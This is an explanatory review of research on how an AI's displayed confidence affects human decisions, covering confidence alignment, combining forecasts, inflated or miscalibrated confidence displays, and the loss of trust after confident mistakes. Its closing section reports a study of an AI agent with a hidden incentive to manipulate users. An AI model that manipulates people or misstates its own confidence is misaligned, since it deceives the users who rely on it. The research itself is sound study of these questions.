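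The comparison between tasks is weak evidence that alignment helps. If misalignment were holding people back, their largest shortfall against the AI should be on the census task, which is the least aligned, but there it is only 0.1 points. The largest shortfall, 4.7 points, is on art, the second-best aligned task. On cities, people lead the AI by only 0.3 points. The four tasks also rank in the same order on ECE as on alignment, so calibration alone would explain any pattern equally well.

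The drops are also based on few questions. Each task had about 32, or around four for each of the AI's eight bins, so a cell with 30 or more predictions may reflect many people's answers to the same few questions. A 22-point drop on sarcasm might come from one or two misleading Reddit comments.

The main gap, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge, is that they used data others had gathered, so nobody had changed the alignment while keeping the task the same. They ask readers to treat the conclusions with caution until someone does. Two years later, they studied the question with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025).

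### No safe rule for combining two calibrated forecasts

Suppose the officer, like the AI, is calibrated, though people usually aren't. Pooling their forecasts can still make the pair less accurate than either would be alone, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

They consider rules that take each forecaster's probability and return a yes or a no. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate forecaster. This is a low bar, since a team would normally hope to beat its better member. Their theorem is that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same forecaster. It may depart from that forecaster only when another one is completely certain, giving 0% or 100%. (What the rule does when the chosen forecaster gives exactly 50% makes no difference to accuracy.)

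An invented set of 340 applicants, built by the recipe in their proof, shows how pooling fails:

| Applicants | Officer's forecast | AI's forecast | What happens | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 40% | all default | 60% |
| 120 | 80% | 100% | all repay | 90% |
| 20 | 100% | 40% | all repay | 70% |
| 30 | 40% | 80% | all default | 60% |
| 120 | 100% | 80% | all repay | 90% |
| 20 | 40% | 100% | all repay | 70% |

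The officer gives 80% to 150 people, of whom 120 repay, and 40% to 50 people, of whom 20 repay. Everyone she gives 100% repays. She is therefore perfectly calibrated, and by symmetry so is the AI. If each decides alone, lending whenever the forecast is above 50%, each makes 50 mistakes and is right 85.3% of the time. If they lend whenever the average of their forecasts is above 50%, they lend to all 60 defaulters and are right 82.4% of the time, worse than either alone. Following whoever is more confident gives the same result, because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is.

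When the officer gives people an 80% chance of repaying, 80% of them repay overall, but none of those for whom the AI displayed 40% do. Peng and colleagues point out that a forecaster's number is in general no longer calibrated once you also know the other's. Even a 95% can be far off in the cases where the two disagree. Only certain forecasts are sure to stay calibrated, because if everyone given 100% repays, no extra information can change that. This permits one arrangement with a guarantee, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct an obvious mistake. If the officer decides and the AI overrides her only when its confidence is 100%, mistakes fall from 50 to 30 and 91.2% of decisions are right.

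The AI's confidence in this example is perfectly aligned with the officer's, since raising either forecast without lowering the other never lowers the chance of repayment. Lending only when at least one forecast is 100% is therefore a monotone policy that is always right. But the officer can't tell from the two forecasts alone which monotone policy is right, and averaging them, the obvious candidate, does harm. To find the right policy, she needs records of what happened for each combination of forecasts.

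Multicalibration uses such records. The software learns from them in advance how to recompute its number from the officer's opinion, so she ends up following one forecaster, the recomputed AI, which is the kind of rule the theorem allows. Peng and colleagues find that the successful methods of combining forecasts rely either on this sort of learning or on forecasters whose errors are independent. Juries and crowds can benefit from independence, but nobody can guarantee it between a person and an AI that look at the same case.

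The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that any rule other than following one forecaster will sometimes fail, but not how often. It also covers only yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy. When probability forecasts are scored by their squared gap from the outcome, averaging two forecasts is never worse than relying on the worse one. Whether the theorem extends to decisions with more than two options is an open problem.

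### Combining the two by formula, or choosing between them

Instead of having the AI advise the person, software can merge the person's answer with the AI's probabilities or decide case by case which of the two should answer. Nalisnick and colleagues examined both methods, again assuming that the person and the AI are each calibrated for some grouping of cases.

When software merges the person's answer with the AI's prediction, the result can stay calibrated for the AI's groups, but in general it doesn't for the person's, because she gives only a single answer and not how sure she was. In a simulation, the merged predictions had an ECE of zero for the AI's groups. For the person's groups, the ECE was 0.09 when she and the AI had overlapping information and 0.14 when their information was separate. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest asking the person several times, or multicalibrating the AI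 against the person's confidence, which is also the 2023 remedy.

A common formula for combining an AI's confidence with a person's answer multiplies the AI's odds by the strength of the person's answer, which can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the AI gives an applicant an 80% chance of repaying a loan, or odds of 4 to 1. The loan officer also predicts repayment, as she does for 80% of applicants who repay and 20% of those who don't, so her answer multiplies the odds by 4. The formula gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If her opinion came from an interview that the AI had no access to, and her errors are independent of the AI's, 94% is right. But if her opinion came from the same file the AI used, and the AI had already extracted all the useful information from it, the answer should still be 80%.

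Better calibration doesn't always improve the combined predictions of a person and an AI. Nalisnick and colleagues merged a classifier's predictions with 145 people's answers about a set of images, and varied how well calibrated the classifier's confidence was. The best-calibrated version never produced the best merged predictions. In a second experiment, on photographs of skin lesions, they replaced the people with simulated experts. The best-calibrated classifier gave the most accurate merged predictions when the expert saw only the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion, but the worst-calibrated one did when the expert saw the same photograph as the classifier. Software did the merging in both experiments, so they don't show how a person would react to seeing the AI's confidence. They do suggest that the most useful confidence depends on how much the person's information overlaps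 with the AI's.

Choosing between the person and the AI is even harder when the person has private information. Say that for a certain kind of applicant the AI is right 70% of the time. The officer is right 95% of the time if she has a letter from the employer and 55% if she doesn't, and she has one in half the cases. The software has no data on the letters, so it uses her average of 75% and sends her all of these applicants. If it could tell which applicants had letters, it would leave the rest to the AI, and the two together would be right 82.5% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this kind of loss disappears only if the private information never changes which of the two is the better judge. They therefore favour combining the two predictions over dividing up the cases when people know a great deal that the system doesn't.

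## Does fitting the AI's confidence to the person's own confidence improve decisions?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared four tasks in 2023. In 2025 they followed up with a card game for 703 participants, keeping the task the same and varying how well the AI's confidence was aligned with the person's. Confidence is aligned when the true chance of an outcome never falls as the AI's and the person's confidence rise. People whose confidence was naturally well aligned with the AI's recovered much better from a bad first guess. Recomputing the AI's confidence to improve the alignment also helped, but only by about two percentage points.

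### The card game

In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones. The game drew one card at random from the pile, and participants guessed its colour and said how likely it was to be red. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red, could revise both answers, and learned the colour. A correct final guess won a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

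The researchers set the AI's numbers themselves, using 12 values from 1/13 to 12/13. For each value, they made two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the number implied and one with fewer by the same amount. For example, 62% implies 40 reds in a pile of 65 cards, and the two piles might have 50 reds and 30 reds. Participants played each kind of pile once, so across the two, a card was red 62% of the time when the AI displayed 62%, and the AI was perfectly calibrated.

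To change the alignment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez left this AI alone and changed which cards people saw. One group saw a random sample of the pile. For a second group, the game biased the sample towards the AI's number. When the pile had more reds than the AI's number implied, the game cut the odds of showing a red card to a quarter, and when it had fewer, it multiplied them by four. For a third group, the game biased the sample away from the AI's number by doing the reverse. In the example, the sampling rule gives these average shares of red cards:

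| Group | Reds shown from the pile that is 77% red | Reds shown from the pile that is 46% red |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 77% | 46% |
| Biased towards the AI | 54% | 73% |
| Biased away from the AI | 92% | 21% |

The bias towards the AI is strong enough that people in that group see more reds from the pile that has fewer, so they are more confident in red when red is less likely. The AI displays 62% in both cases, but the true chance of red falls from 77% to 46% as the person's confidence rises, which violates alignment.

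A fourth group also saw cards biased towards the AI, but the AI's confidence was multicalibrated, meaning it was recomputed to be right on average at each level of the person's own confidence. The researchers fitted this correction to games played by 302 of the 703 participants. The rest made up the four groups, with about 100 people in each.

### Two measures of alignment

The maximum alignment error (MAE) is the largest fall in the true chance between any two situations where neither confidence falls:

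MAE = largest value of P(red | h, a) − P(red | h′, a′), over all pairs with h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′

Here h is the person's confidence, sorted into four levels from very low to very high, and a is the AI's. If red comes up 50% of the time in one situation and 30% in another where both confidences are higher, the MAE is at least 0.20. The expected alignment error (EAE) averages the falls over all such pairs, counting a rise as zero. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured both, along with the ordinary calibration error:

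| Group | People analysed | MAE | EAE | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 79 | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI | 85 | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI | 85 | 0.20 | 0.0069 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards the AI, confidence corrected | 91 | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.033 |

The manipulation worked, and the correction cut the maximum error by 40% and the expected error by about two thirds. In the 2023 comparison, the best-aligned tasks were also the best calibrated, which made the effects of alignment and calibration hard to separate. In the card game, however, the worst-aligned of the three uncorrected groups had the lowest calibration error (last column), so better calibration can't explain why the other two did better.

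The researchers excluded 61 of the 401 people in the four groups for showing unusual confidence on more than one of three simple test games. They excluded 20 from the random-sample group and only nine from the corrected group, so the groups may be slightly less comparable than random assignment would make them.

### A gap of 15 points and a gap of two

Because the drawn card depends partly on luck, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez scored a guess as good if it matched the majority colour of the pile. They measured how often the final guess was good, separately for games with a bad first guess and games with a good one. For each comparison they calculated an evidence ratio, the odds that the better-aligned group's rate of good final guesses was truly higher.

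| Comparison | After a bad first guess | After a good first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Each better-aligned group against the group biased towards the AI | at least 15 points higher (ratio over 100) | 1 or 2 points lower (ratio under 1) |
| Corrected confidence against uncorrected | 2 points higher (ratio 2.59) | 2 points higher (ratio over 100) |

With good natural alignment, people were far more likely to recover from a bad first guess, but slightly more likely to abandon a good one. Correcting the AI's confidence helped much less. An evidence ratio of 2.59 means about a 72% chance that the correction helped people recover from bad guesses at all, which is weak evidence. There is strong evidence that it helped people keep good guesses, but only two more out of every 100.

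The people compared in the first row differed in both their alignment and the cards they saw. Those in the second row saw cards chosen in the same way and differed only in the confidence the AI showed them. Designers can change only that number, so the two-point gain is the better guide to what they can achieve.

### Did alignment cause the larger gap?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that the groups played different numbers of misleading games. To allow for this, they looked at good and bad first guesses separately, but the bad guesses still aren't comparable across groups, because the sampling rule also affects whether the AI can correct them.

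Two participants, one in each group, might see the same biased sample that is 73% red, drawn from a pile that is 46% red, and both wrongly guess red. In the group biased towards the AI, the game oversamples reds only when the AI's number is higher than the pile's true share, so the AI might display 62%, which supports the mistake. In the group biased away from the AI, the game oversamples reds only when the AI's number is lower than the true share, so the AI might display 38%, which is useful because it contradicts the mistake.

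So the design itself could produce much of the 15-point gap. The results fit this explanation, since the AI and the person's first guess disagreed more often in the better-aligned groups. Misalignment does partly mean that the person's errors and the AI's coincide. But when the AI happens to contradict a person's mistakes, its advice would help for reasons that have little to do with whether the confidence numbers rise in the right order.

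The theory doesn't explain the gap either. In the theory, poor alignment lowers the best score that people with monotone policies can reach, and the participants' decisions were monotone on average. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated this best score for each group and found that it barely differed between groups, while people's actual accuracy differed more. So people in the worst-aligned group could have scored nearly as well as the others if they had known how to combine the two confidences.

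This helps explain the small gain from the correction, since misalignment had done little harm to begin with. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer bins or more data, because the corrected group's maximum error was still twice that of the random-sample group. Participants may also have used the corrected number badly. Their best response was to follow it as it stood, but they had been told only that the AI saw every card and might make errors.

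### Alignment and the speed of learning

If people in the worst-aligned group could have done nearly as well as the others but didn't, good decision policies may be harder to learn when alignment is poor. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (May 2026) offers theoretical support for this. It measures learning by regret, the total loss compared with using the best policy from the start.

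Without alignment, someone has to learn what to do for each pair of confidences separately. What happens to applicants the loan officer doubts when the AI displays 60% tells her nothing about those she doubts when it displays 70%. For any method of learning, there is a situation in which the regret after T decisions is at least proportional to

√(levels of the person's confidence × levels of the AI's confidence × T)

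With perfect alignment, she has to learn only one cut-off for each level of her own confidence, and the regret is at most proportional to

√(levels of the person's confidence × T × log T)

If the AI displays 100 different values instead of 10, the worst-case loss without alignment roughly triples, while the guarantee with alignment stays the same. Either way, the average loss per decision shrinks with experience.

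Alignment is imperfect in practice. Someone who learns cut-offs will then settle on the best ones, but these may be worse than the best policy. If only accuracy matters, the 2023 theory limits the gap between the two to 2.5 times the maximum alignment error. In the card game, that is 15 percentage points for the random-sample group and 50 for the group biased towards the AI. The 50-point limit is nearly useless, since guessing at random is right half the time.

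In practice, the learning methods usually worked well without perfect alignment. The researchers replayed the card-game data and the data from Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks in random order, 100 times each. They compared methods that look for cut-offs with one that learns about each pair of human and AI confidences separately. The cut-off methods found the best policy with less regret in all four card-game groups and on three of the four tasks. These methods need only a weaker condition than perfect alignment, that the true chance rises with the AI's confidence at each level of the person's own. This condition roughly held in every case except the census task, where the maximum alignment error was 0.673 and the cut-off methods lost their advantage.

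These learners were algorithms that kept a perfect tally of past outcomes, and nobody has shown that people learn in the same way. The card-game participants saw the result of every round, but 24 rounds is very little experience for learning how to combine their own confidence with the AI's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that with more rounds, people in the better-aligned groups would learn when to trust themselves over the AI. This is a guess, though the learning result makes it plausible.

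### What the method needs

To fit the AI's confidence to a person's, the designer has to know how sure the person is before she sees the advice, which is how Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define her confidence in the 2023 theory. If she reports it afterwards, the AI's number has already influenced her answer, so the software would be adjusting its display partly to its own effect on her. Asking for an opinion every time also slows people down, and they may answer carelessly. A careless answer puts the case in the wrong confidence level, so the software displays a number fitted to different cases.

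The second requirement is enough data at each level. The card-game correction used four levels with five bins each. Of the 302 extra participants, 260 remained after exclusions, and they played about 6,200 games, or roughly 300 per bin. Even so, the correction removed less than half of the maximum error. The researchers also computed each bin's number from the true share of reds in the piles, which is more precise than counting the colours of the drawn cards. A bank couldn't do this, because it knows only whether each borrower repaid, which is like knowing only the drawn card.

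It takes a lot of data even to find out how well aligned an AI is. The 2026 analysis regrouped the 2023 data on the four tasks, with four levels of the person's confidence instead of three and ten of the AI's instead of eight. (The 2023 figures also leave out the smallest cells.)

| Task | Largest drop, 2023 grouping | Largest drop, 2026 grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1.3 points | 6.5 points |
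| Art | 5.8 points | 10.8 points |
| Sarcasm | 22.4 points | 13.0 points |
| Census | 29.8 points | 67.3 points |

This measure is a maximum, so a single odd cell can change it a lot, and finer groups produce more odd cells. The census task comes out worst both times, but a designer who used the measure to choose between two AI models could easily pick the wrong one.

Finally, the relation between the two confidences has to stay the same after the fitting. The 2026 analysis assumes that the AI and the degree of alignment are fixed, and leaves changes over time to future work. An update to the AI would break this assumption, but a designer would know about the update, whereas changes in the person are harder to notice.

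### When people's confidence moves towards the AI's

People's confidence drifts towards the AI's, and in *As Confidence Aligns* part of the drift remained after people stopped working with the AI. Researchers asked 270 people to predict from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 predictions and had an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. People always recorded their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's output for that case.

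The gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's 80.4% shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations when the AI was present, and was still about 0.3 smaller in the last 40 predictions. Some people who had been surer than the AI became less sure, so the AI did not simply make everyone more confident. The shift was similar whether the AI advised people, worked as their equal or decided on its own while they watched. People's accuracy, which averaged 64% without the AI's help, did not change significantly.

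The effect lasted among people who got no feedback but weakened among those who learned after each prediction whether they had been right. In the feedback group, the gap in the last 40 predictions was no longer significantly smaller than at the start.

This is a problem for any method that relies on the person's confidence, even if the person reports it before seeing the advice. People in this experiment did so, and the AI's confidence on earlier cases still changed theirs. Their confidence may also have become less informative. In the first 40 predictions, more confident people were slightly more accurate (r = 0.17), but the correlation was 0.06 with the AI present and 0.03 afterwards, and neither was significant. The first correlation was already small, so the decline could be partly chance.

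Suppose an AI working alone would display a 70% chance of repayment for each of 200 loan applicants. The loan officer's own confidence in repayment is below 60% for 100 of them, of whom 60 repay, and 60% or higher for the other 100, of whom 80 repay. Software that fits the display to her confidence therefore shows 60% for the first group and 80% for the second. After weeks of seeing numbers higher than her own, she becomes more confident, and 50 applicants move from the first group to the second. If 30 of those 50 repay, the second group now has 150 applicants, of whom 110, or 73%, repay. The software still displays 80% for them.

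If she puts all 200 applicants in the upper level, the software displays 80% for everyone, but 70% of them repay. The designer could refit the software to her new answers, but it would then display 70% for everyone, as the AI would have done without asking her. The display would no longer reflect what she noticed in the interviews, even if she judges applicants as well as before.

The card game gives some reason to think the shift is not inevitable. In all four groups, people's initial confidence stayed centred on the share of red cards they had just seen, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found no difference between the groups in how far it was from that share. But those participants could count their evidence and got feedback in every round, whereas a loan officer has only an impression from an interview and may wait years to find out whether she was right.

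## What happens to trust when the confidence turns out to be wrong?

An adjusted confidence display works only while people believe it, so its designer needs to know how easily people notice the adjustment and how they react. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers could notice an inflated 80% within days, whereas a loan officer could not. In short experiments, people who got no feedback rarely noticed. Those who did find out trusted both the AI's answers and its confidence numbers less, and ignored good advice as a result.

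### Ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments at the National University of Singapore on what happens to trust when an AI's confidence turns out to be wrong. They reported the results in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, which has also circulated as *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* with the same main accuracy figures.

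In one experiment, 126 people looked at photographs and said whether each came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, with 42 people in each group. Individual confidence values varied by up to 15 points around the average, so the overconfident AI showed values from 65% to 95%.

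After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of 42 people recognised the underconfident AI, and 11 of 42 the overconfident one. Guessing at random would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people thought the AI was well calibrated, and all three groups rated their trust in its predictions at about 5 out of 7.

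The participants then judged 30 more photographs, again without feedback. Li and colleagues report how often people switched to the AI's right and wrong answers. Since the AI was right on 21 of the 30 photographs and wrong on 9, those rates give the following averages per person:

| Average confidence | Switches to a right answer | Switches to a wrong answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
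| 60% (underconfident) | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 5.7 | 2.5 | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 5.6 | 3.7 | 7.2 points |

The overconfident AI changed people's minds more often, but all of the extra changes were to wrong answers. People were right on about 65% of these photographs without help, so they would have missed about seven of the 21 that the AI got right. With the calibrated display, they already accepted the AI's answer on nearly six of those seven, so inflating its confidence could correct few additional mistakes. The AI here was only five percentage points more accurate than people, whereas in the 2022 trials people were neglecting the advice of an AI that was often much more accurate than they were.

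Li and colleagues also found that switching rates fully explained the loss of accuracy. That is close to true by definition, because a person's accuracy can change only when they switch. The finding doesn't show why people switched.

### What people did when they learned about the flaw

The other experiment had 126 new participants and the same three AIs, but Li and colleagues added help during the practice phase. They told each participant whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, showed the correct answer after every photograph, and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly. The rest did not, although everyone had ticked a box confirming that they understood the explanation.

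The help ended before the 30 main photographs. These are the results, with trust in the AI's predictions on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Average confidence | Trust without help | Trust with help | Switches to a right answer, with help | Switches to a wrong answer, with help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 12.5 points |
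| 80% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 8.0 points |

People who knew that the AI was overconfident followed fewer of its wrong answers than people who didn't know (2.8 against 3.7), but also fewer of its right ones (4.1 against 5.6). Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly different from the 7.2-point gain without help and well below the 12.5-point gain for people who had a calibrated AI and the same help.

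People who learned that an AI was underconfident trusted its answers less, even though this meant the answers were right more often than its confidence scores suggested. The AI's visible mistakes can't explain the drop, because people with the calibrated AI saw it make as many mistakes and their trust didn't fall significantly. Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people apply social expectations to computers and so see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. People who trusted the confidence scores less also tended to trust the predictions less (a correlation of 0.65).

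The wording of the help may have contributed. To explain overconfidence, Li and colleagues used the example of an AI that displays 90% and is right 70% of the time. That is a gap of 20 points, but the gap in the experiment was only 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a displayed 80% would conclude that the AI was right 60% of the time, less often than the average person working alone, so ignoring it would be sensible. This wouldn't explain the response to the underconfident AI, because adding 20 points should have made people follow it much more often than they did.

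These results are discouraging for a designer who plans to inflate the numbers and explain the practice if anyone asks. The explanation did not return people to where they would have been with a calibrated display. However, Li and colleagues raised or lowered the numbers without trying to offset any particular error in how people use advice, so a well-chosen adjustment might still help people who know about it.

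### Five confident mistakes in a row

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, followed people's trust from one answer to the next in a betting game at ETH Zurich. In each round, players saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgment. They then learned whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, so players couldn't know or look up the answers, and the confidence was their only useful clue. A game had 60 rounds and took less than seven minutes on average.

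In ordinary rounds the AI was right 70% of the time. The software picked a confidence between 45% and 85% for right answers, and between 20% and 55% for wrong ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these rounds calibrated, but the numbers do not match how often the AI was right:

| Displayed confidence | Share of answers | Share of these that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 20–45% | 21% | 0% |
| 45–55% | 26% | 67% |
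| 55–85% | 53% | 100% |

With these three bins the ECE is about 0.27, which is very poor calibration. But the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.96. A player who learned to bet that every answer with confidence above 45% was right would win about 91% of bets. The control group, who saw only ordinary rounds, won 89%.

Other players had ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers shown with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary rounds. After the mistakes, they bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and 78% of their bets were right, compared with 89%. Their bets were also about 1.4 cents lower after the mistakes than before.

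Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Bets right up to round 40 | Bets right after round 40 | Earnings from round 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
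| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

The drop in bets was significant after three mistakes but not after one. After five or more, players' judgment partly recovered towards the end as they relearned which answers to believe, but their bets hardly rose. This caution cost them money. Wins and losses were the same size, so anyone who expects to be right more often than not earns the most on average by betting the full 10 cents.

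The harm to judgment is less certain than the harm to bets. After five mistakes, 78% of bets were right in the original comparison, compared with 86% to 90% in this one. A game of a few minutes also can't show how long distrust lasts. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people often use search engines in bursts, and that the time between uses might soften their reaction.

Distrust also spread to questions on which the AI had made no unusual mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and mathematics questions and put the confident mistakes in only one type. Average bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. So a designer who inflates the AI's confidence on one kind of question may also reduce users' trust in its answers to other kinds.

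The behaviour models that designers use to choose a display are less accurate when they ignore a user's history. A model given only the AI's current confidence missed players' bets by 2.9 cents on average, while one also given their earlier bets and decisions missed by 2.0 cents. The size of previous bets was about twice as important to the prediction as the confidence on the screen. The two-stage model behind the 2022 display leaves this history out, so it can't predict what a user will do after a bad run.

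### Why an inflated display is different from a bad run

An inflated display usually raises every number by a smooth rule, so its errors are much harder to notice than the ones in the betting game. In the Singapore practice phase, people with the overconfident AI saw an average confidence of 80%, and the AI got seven of ten answers right. An AI that really was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right in about a third of such samples. A user would need to see the outcomes of about 64 answers before a true rate of 70% fell two standard errors below a displayed 80%. In the betting game, the five mistakes had an average confidence of about 85%. If each answer had really had an 85% chance of being right, all five would be wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

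A smooth rule also preserves the order of the confidence numbers. The answers with the highest displayed confidence are still the most reliable, so users who get feedback can keep favouring them. The run of mistakes temporarily reversed that order, so wrong answers had the highest numbers. This contradicted what players had learned over ten rounds, that an answer above 55% was always right.

An inflated display does produce more confident mistakes over time, though. Say a calibrated AI gives 100 answers at each of four levels of confidence, and the designer inflates them with the log-odds curve from the 2022 study, adding 1 to the log-odds:

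| Calibrated confidence | Displayed confidence | Wrong answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 40 |
| 70% | 86% | 30 |
| 80% | 92% | 20 |
| 90% | 96% | 10 |

The inflation increases the number of wrong answers that users see marked 90% or higher from 10 to 30. All 100 wrong answers now appear at 80% or higher, compared with 30 before, so users can no longer recognize the weakest ones by their low confidence.

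In the betting game, one confident mistake did little measurable damage to trust, but players saw the mistakes early and one after another. Users of an inflated display would see mistakes mixed in with many correct confident answers, which should soften the effect, though nobody seems to have tested by how much. The game is good evidence that conspicuous errors reduce trust, but it can't be used to estimate how much a modest, uniform inflation of confidence would reduce it.

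Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and the 2022 trials by Vodrahalli and colleagues, because those trials used a different design and did not study how miscalibration affects people over time. This seems right, since the 2022 participants never learned which advice was wrong.

### Is it worse to be too sure or too hesitant?

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested underconfidence, by showing some players five right answers with a displayed confidence of only 10% to 40%. These players bet less afterwards than the control group, but the drop was smaller than after confident mistakes. Their earnings fell almost as much, however. Players gained 5.2 cents per round in the control group, 4.2 after underconfident right answers and 4.0 after confident wrong ones. The Singapore experiment without help had a similar outcome. People gained 6.5 points with the underconfident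 AI and 7.2 with the overconfident one.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 184 people, suggests that hesitant advice can even do more harm than overconfident advice. Participants answered 20 logic puzzles, saw an AI's suggestion labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved only about 26% of them. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the eight puzzles where the label suited the suggestion (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), but by only two points on the seven where the label was reversed.

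Fregosi and colleagues report the two kinds of error as odds, which convert to these percentages:

| Situation | Label suits the suggestion | Label is the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong at first, AI right: still wrong at the end | 35% (high confidence) | 86% (low confidence) |
| Person right at first, AI wrong: wrong at the end | 12% (low confidence) | 32% (high confidence) |

Attaching low confidence to good advice raised the share of people who stayed wrong by 51 percentage points. Attaching high confidence to bad advice raised the share who gave up a right answer by about 20 points. Most people were wrong at first, so they had far more chances to miss good advice than to follow bad advice. If people knew more than the AI, following bad advice could easily become the bigger problem.

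The study's design limits what we can conclude from these figures. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the puzzles with misleading labels may have been harder for other reasons. The labels were also as misleading as possible, whereas an adjusted display would rarely mark its best advice as its worst. Fregosi and colleagues say their results partly contrast with the 2022 study, but they tested labels that were wrong about individual answers, which is much closer to the ETH Zurich mistakes than to smoothly inflated confidence.

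Participants also rated how useful each suggestion was, from 1 to 4. Suggestions with suitable labels averaged 2.21 and those with misleading labels 2.09, a significant difference. Fregosi and colleagues think people may have sensed the mismatch although nobody had told them about it. But the level of confidence displayed had a larger effect on the ratings. Suggestions shown with high confidence averaged 2.48 and those shown with low confidence 1.87, a gap five times as large.

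Designers will hear more about overconfidence than underconfidence, because users who act on a confident wrong answer often find out and complain, while those who ignore a hesitant right answer may never learn what they missed. Designers who judge a display by how much people trust it will therefore tend to prefer understated confidence, even where it causes users to miss just as many right answers.

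### What exposure costs a human adviser

Fregosi and colleagues draw on psychological research into the same problem with human advisers. People commonly treat confidence as a sign of accuracy (the confidence heuristic), especially when they can't check the accuracy directly.

Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013) that confident advisers gained credibility when they were accurate but received low ratings when they turned out to be inaccurate. When information about accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying the adviser's record. If users treat an AI the same way, an inflated confidence display will make them less likely to check the AI's accuracy, and so less likely to discover the inflation.

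In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun and colleagues found that an error did more harm to a witness who had been confident about it than to one who had not. After an error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible. This is reasonable. Suppose two witnesses each describe ten details of a robbery and get nine right. One is certain of all ten, and the other is unsure only about the one she gets wrong. A juror who discovers the errors can still believe everything the hesitant witness was certain of, but has to doubt every detail the other witness gave.

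An inflated display makes a hesitant AI look more certain. It still ranks the answers in the correct order of confidence, but it shows 80% for an answer that a calibrated display would mark 60%. If users find out that such an answer was wrong, they have reason to doubt the AI's other confident answers too.

People may react differently to misplaced confidence from an AI than from a human adviser. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite research in which people judged underconfident individuals more kindly than overconfident ones. Their betting results fit that pattern, but they warn against assuming that reactions to people carry over to machines. The Singapore results are a reason to take this warning seriously, since people there lost about as much trust in an underconfident AI as in an overconfident one.

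### Finding out that someone did it on purpose

None of these AI experiments told people that a designer had deliberately distorted the confidence. Li and colleagues told participants that the AI "is overconfident", which sounds like a flaw in the AI. Dhuliawala and colleagues let players see the mistakes without explaining them, and Fregosi and colleagues gave no explanation either. As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested how users react to learning that someone adjusted the numbers to influence them.

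The closest evidence comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studied an AI agent with a hidden incentive to manipulate people. Participants whose interface exposed the agent's manipulative tactics rated their trust in its good intentions at 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 in the control group. Seeing the tactics changed their opinion of the agent, especially of its character, more than their stated willingness to rely on its advice.

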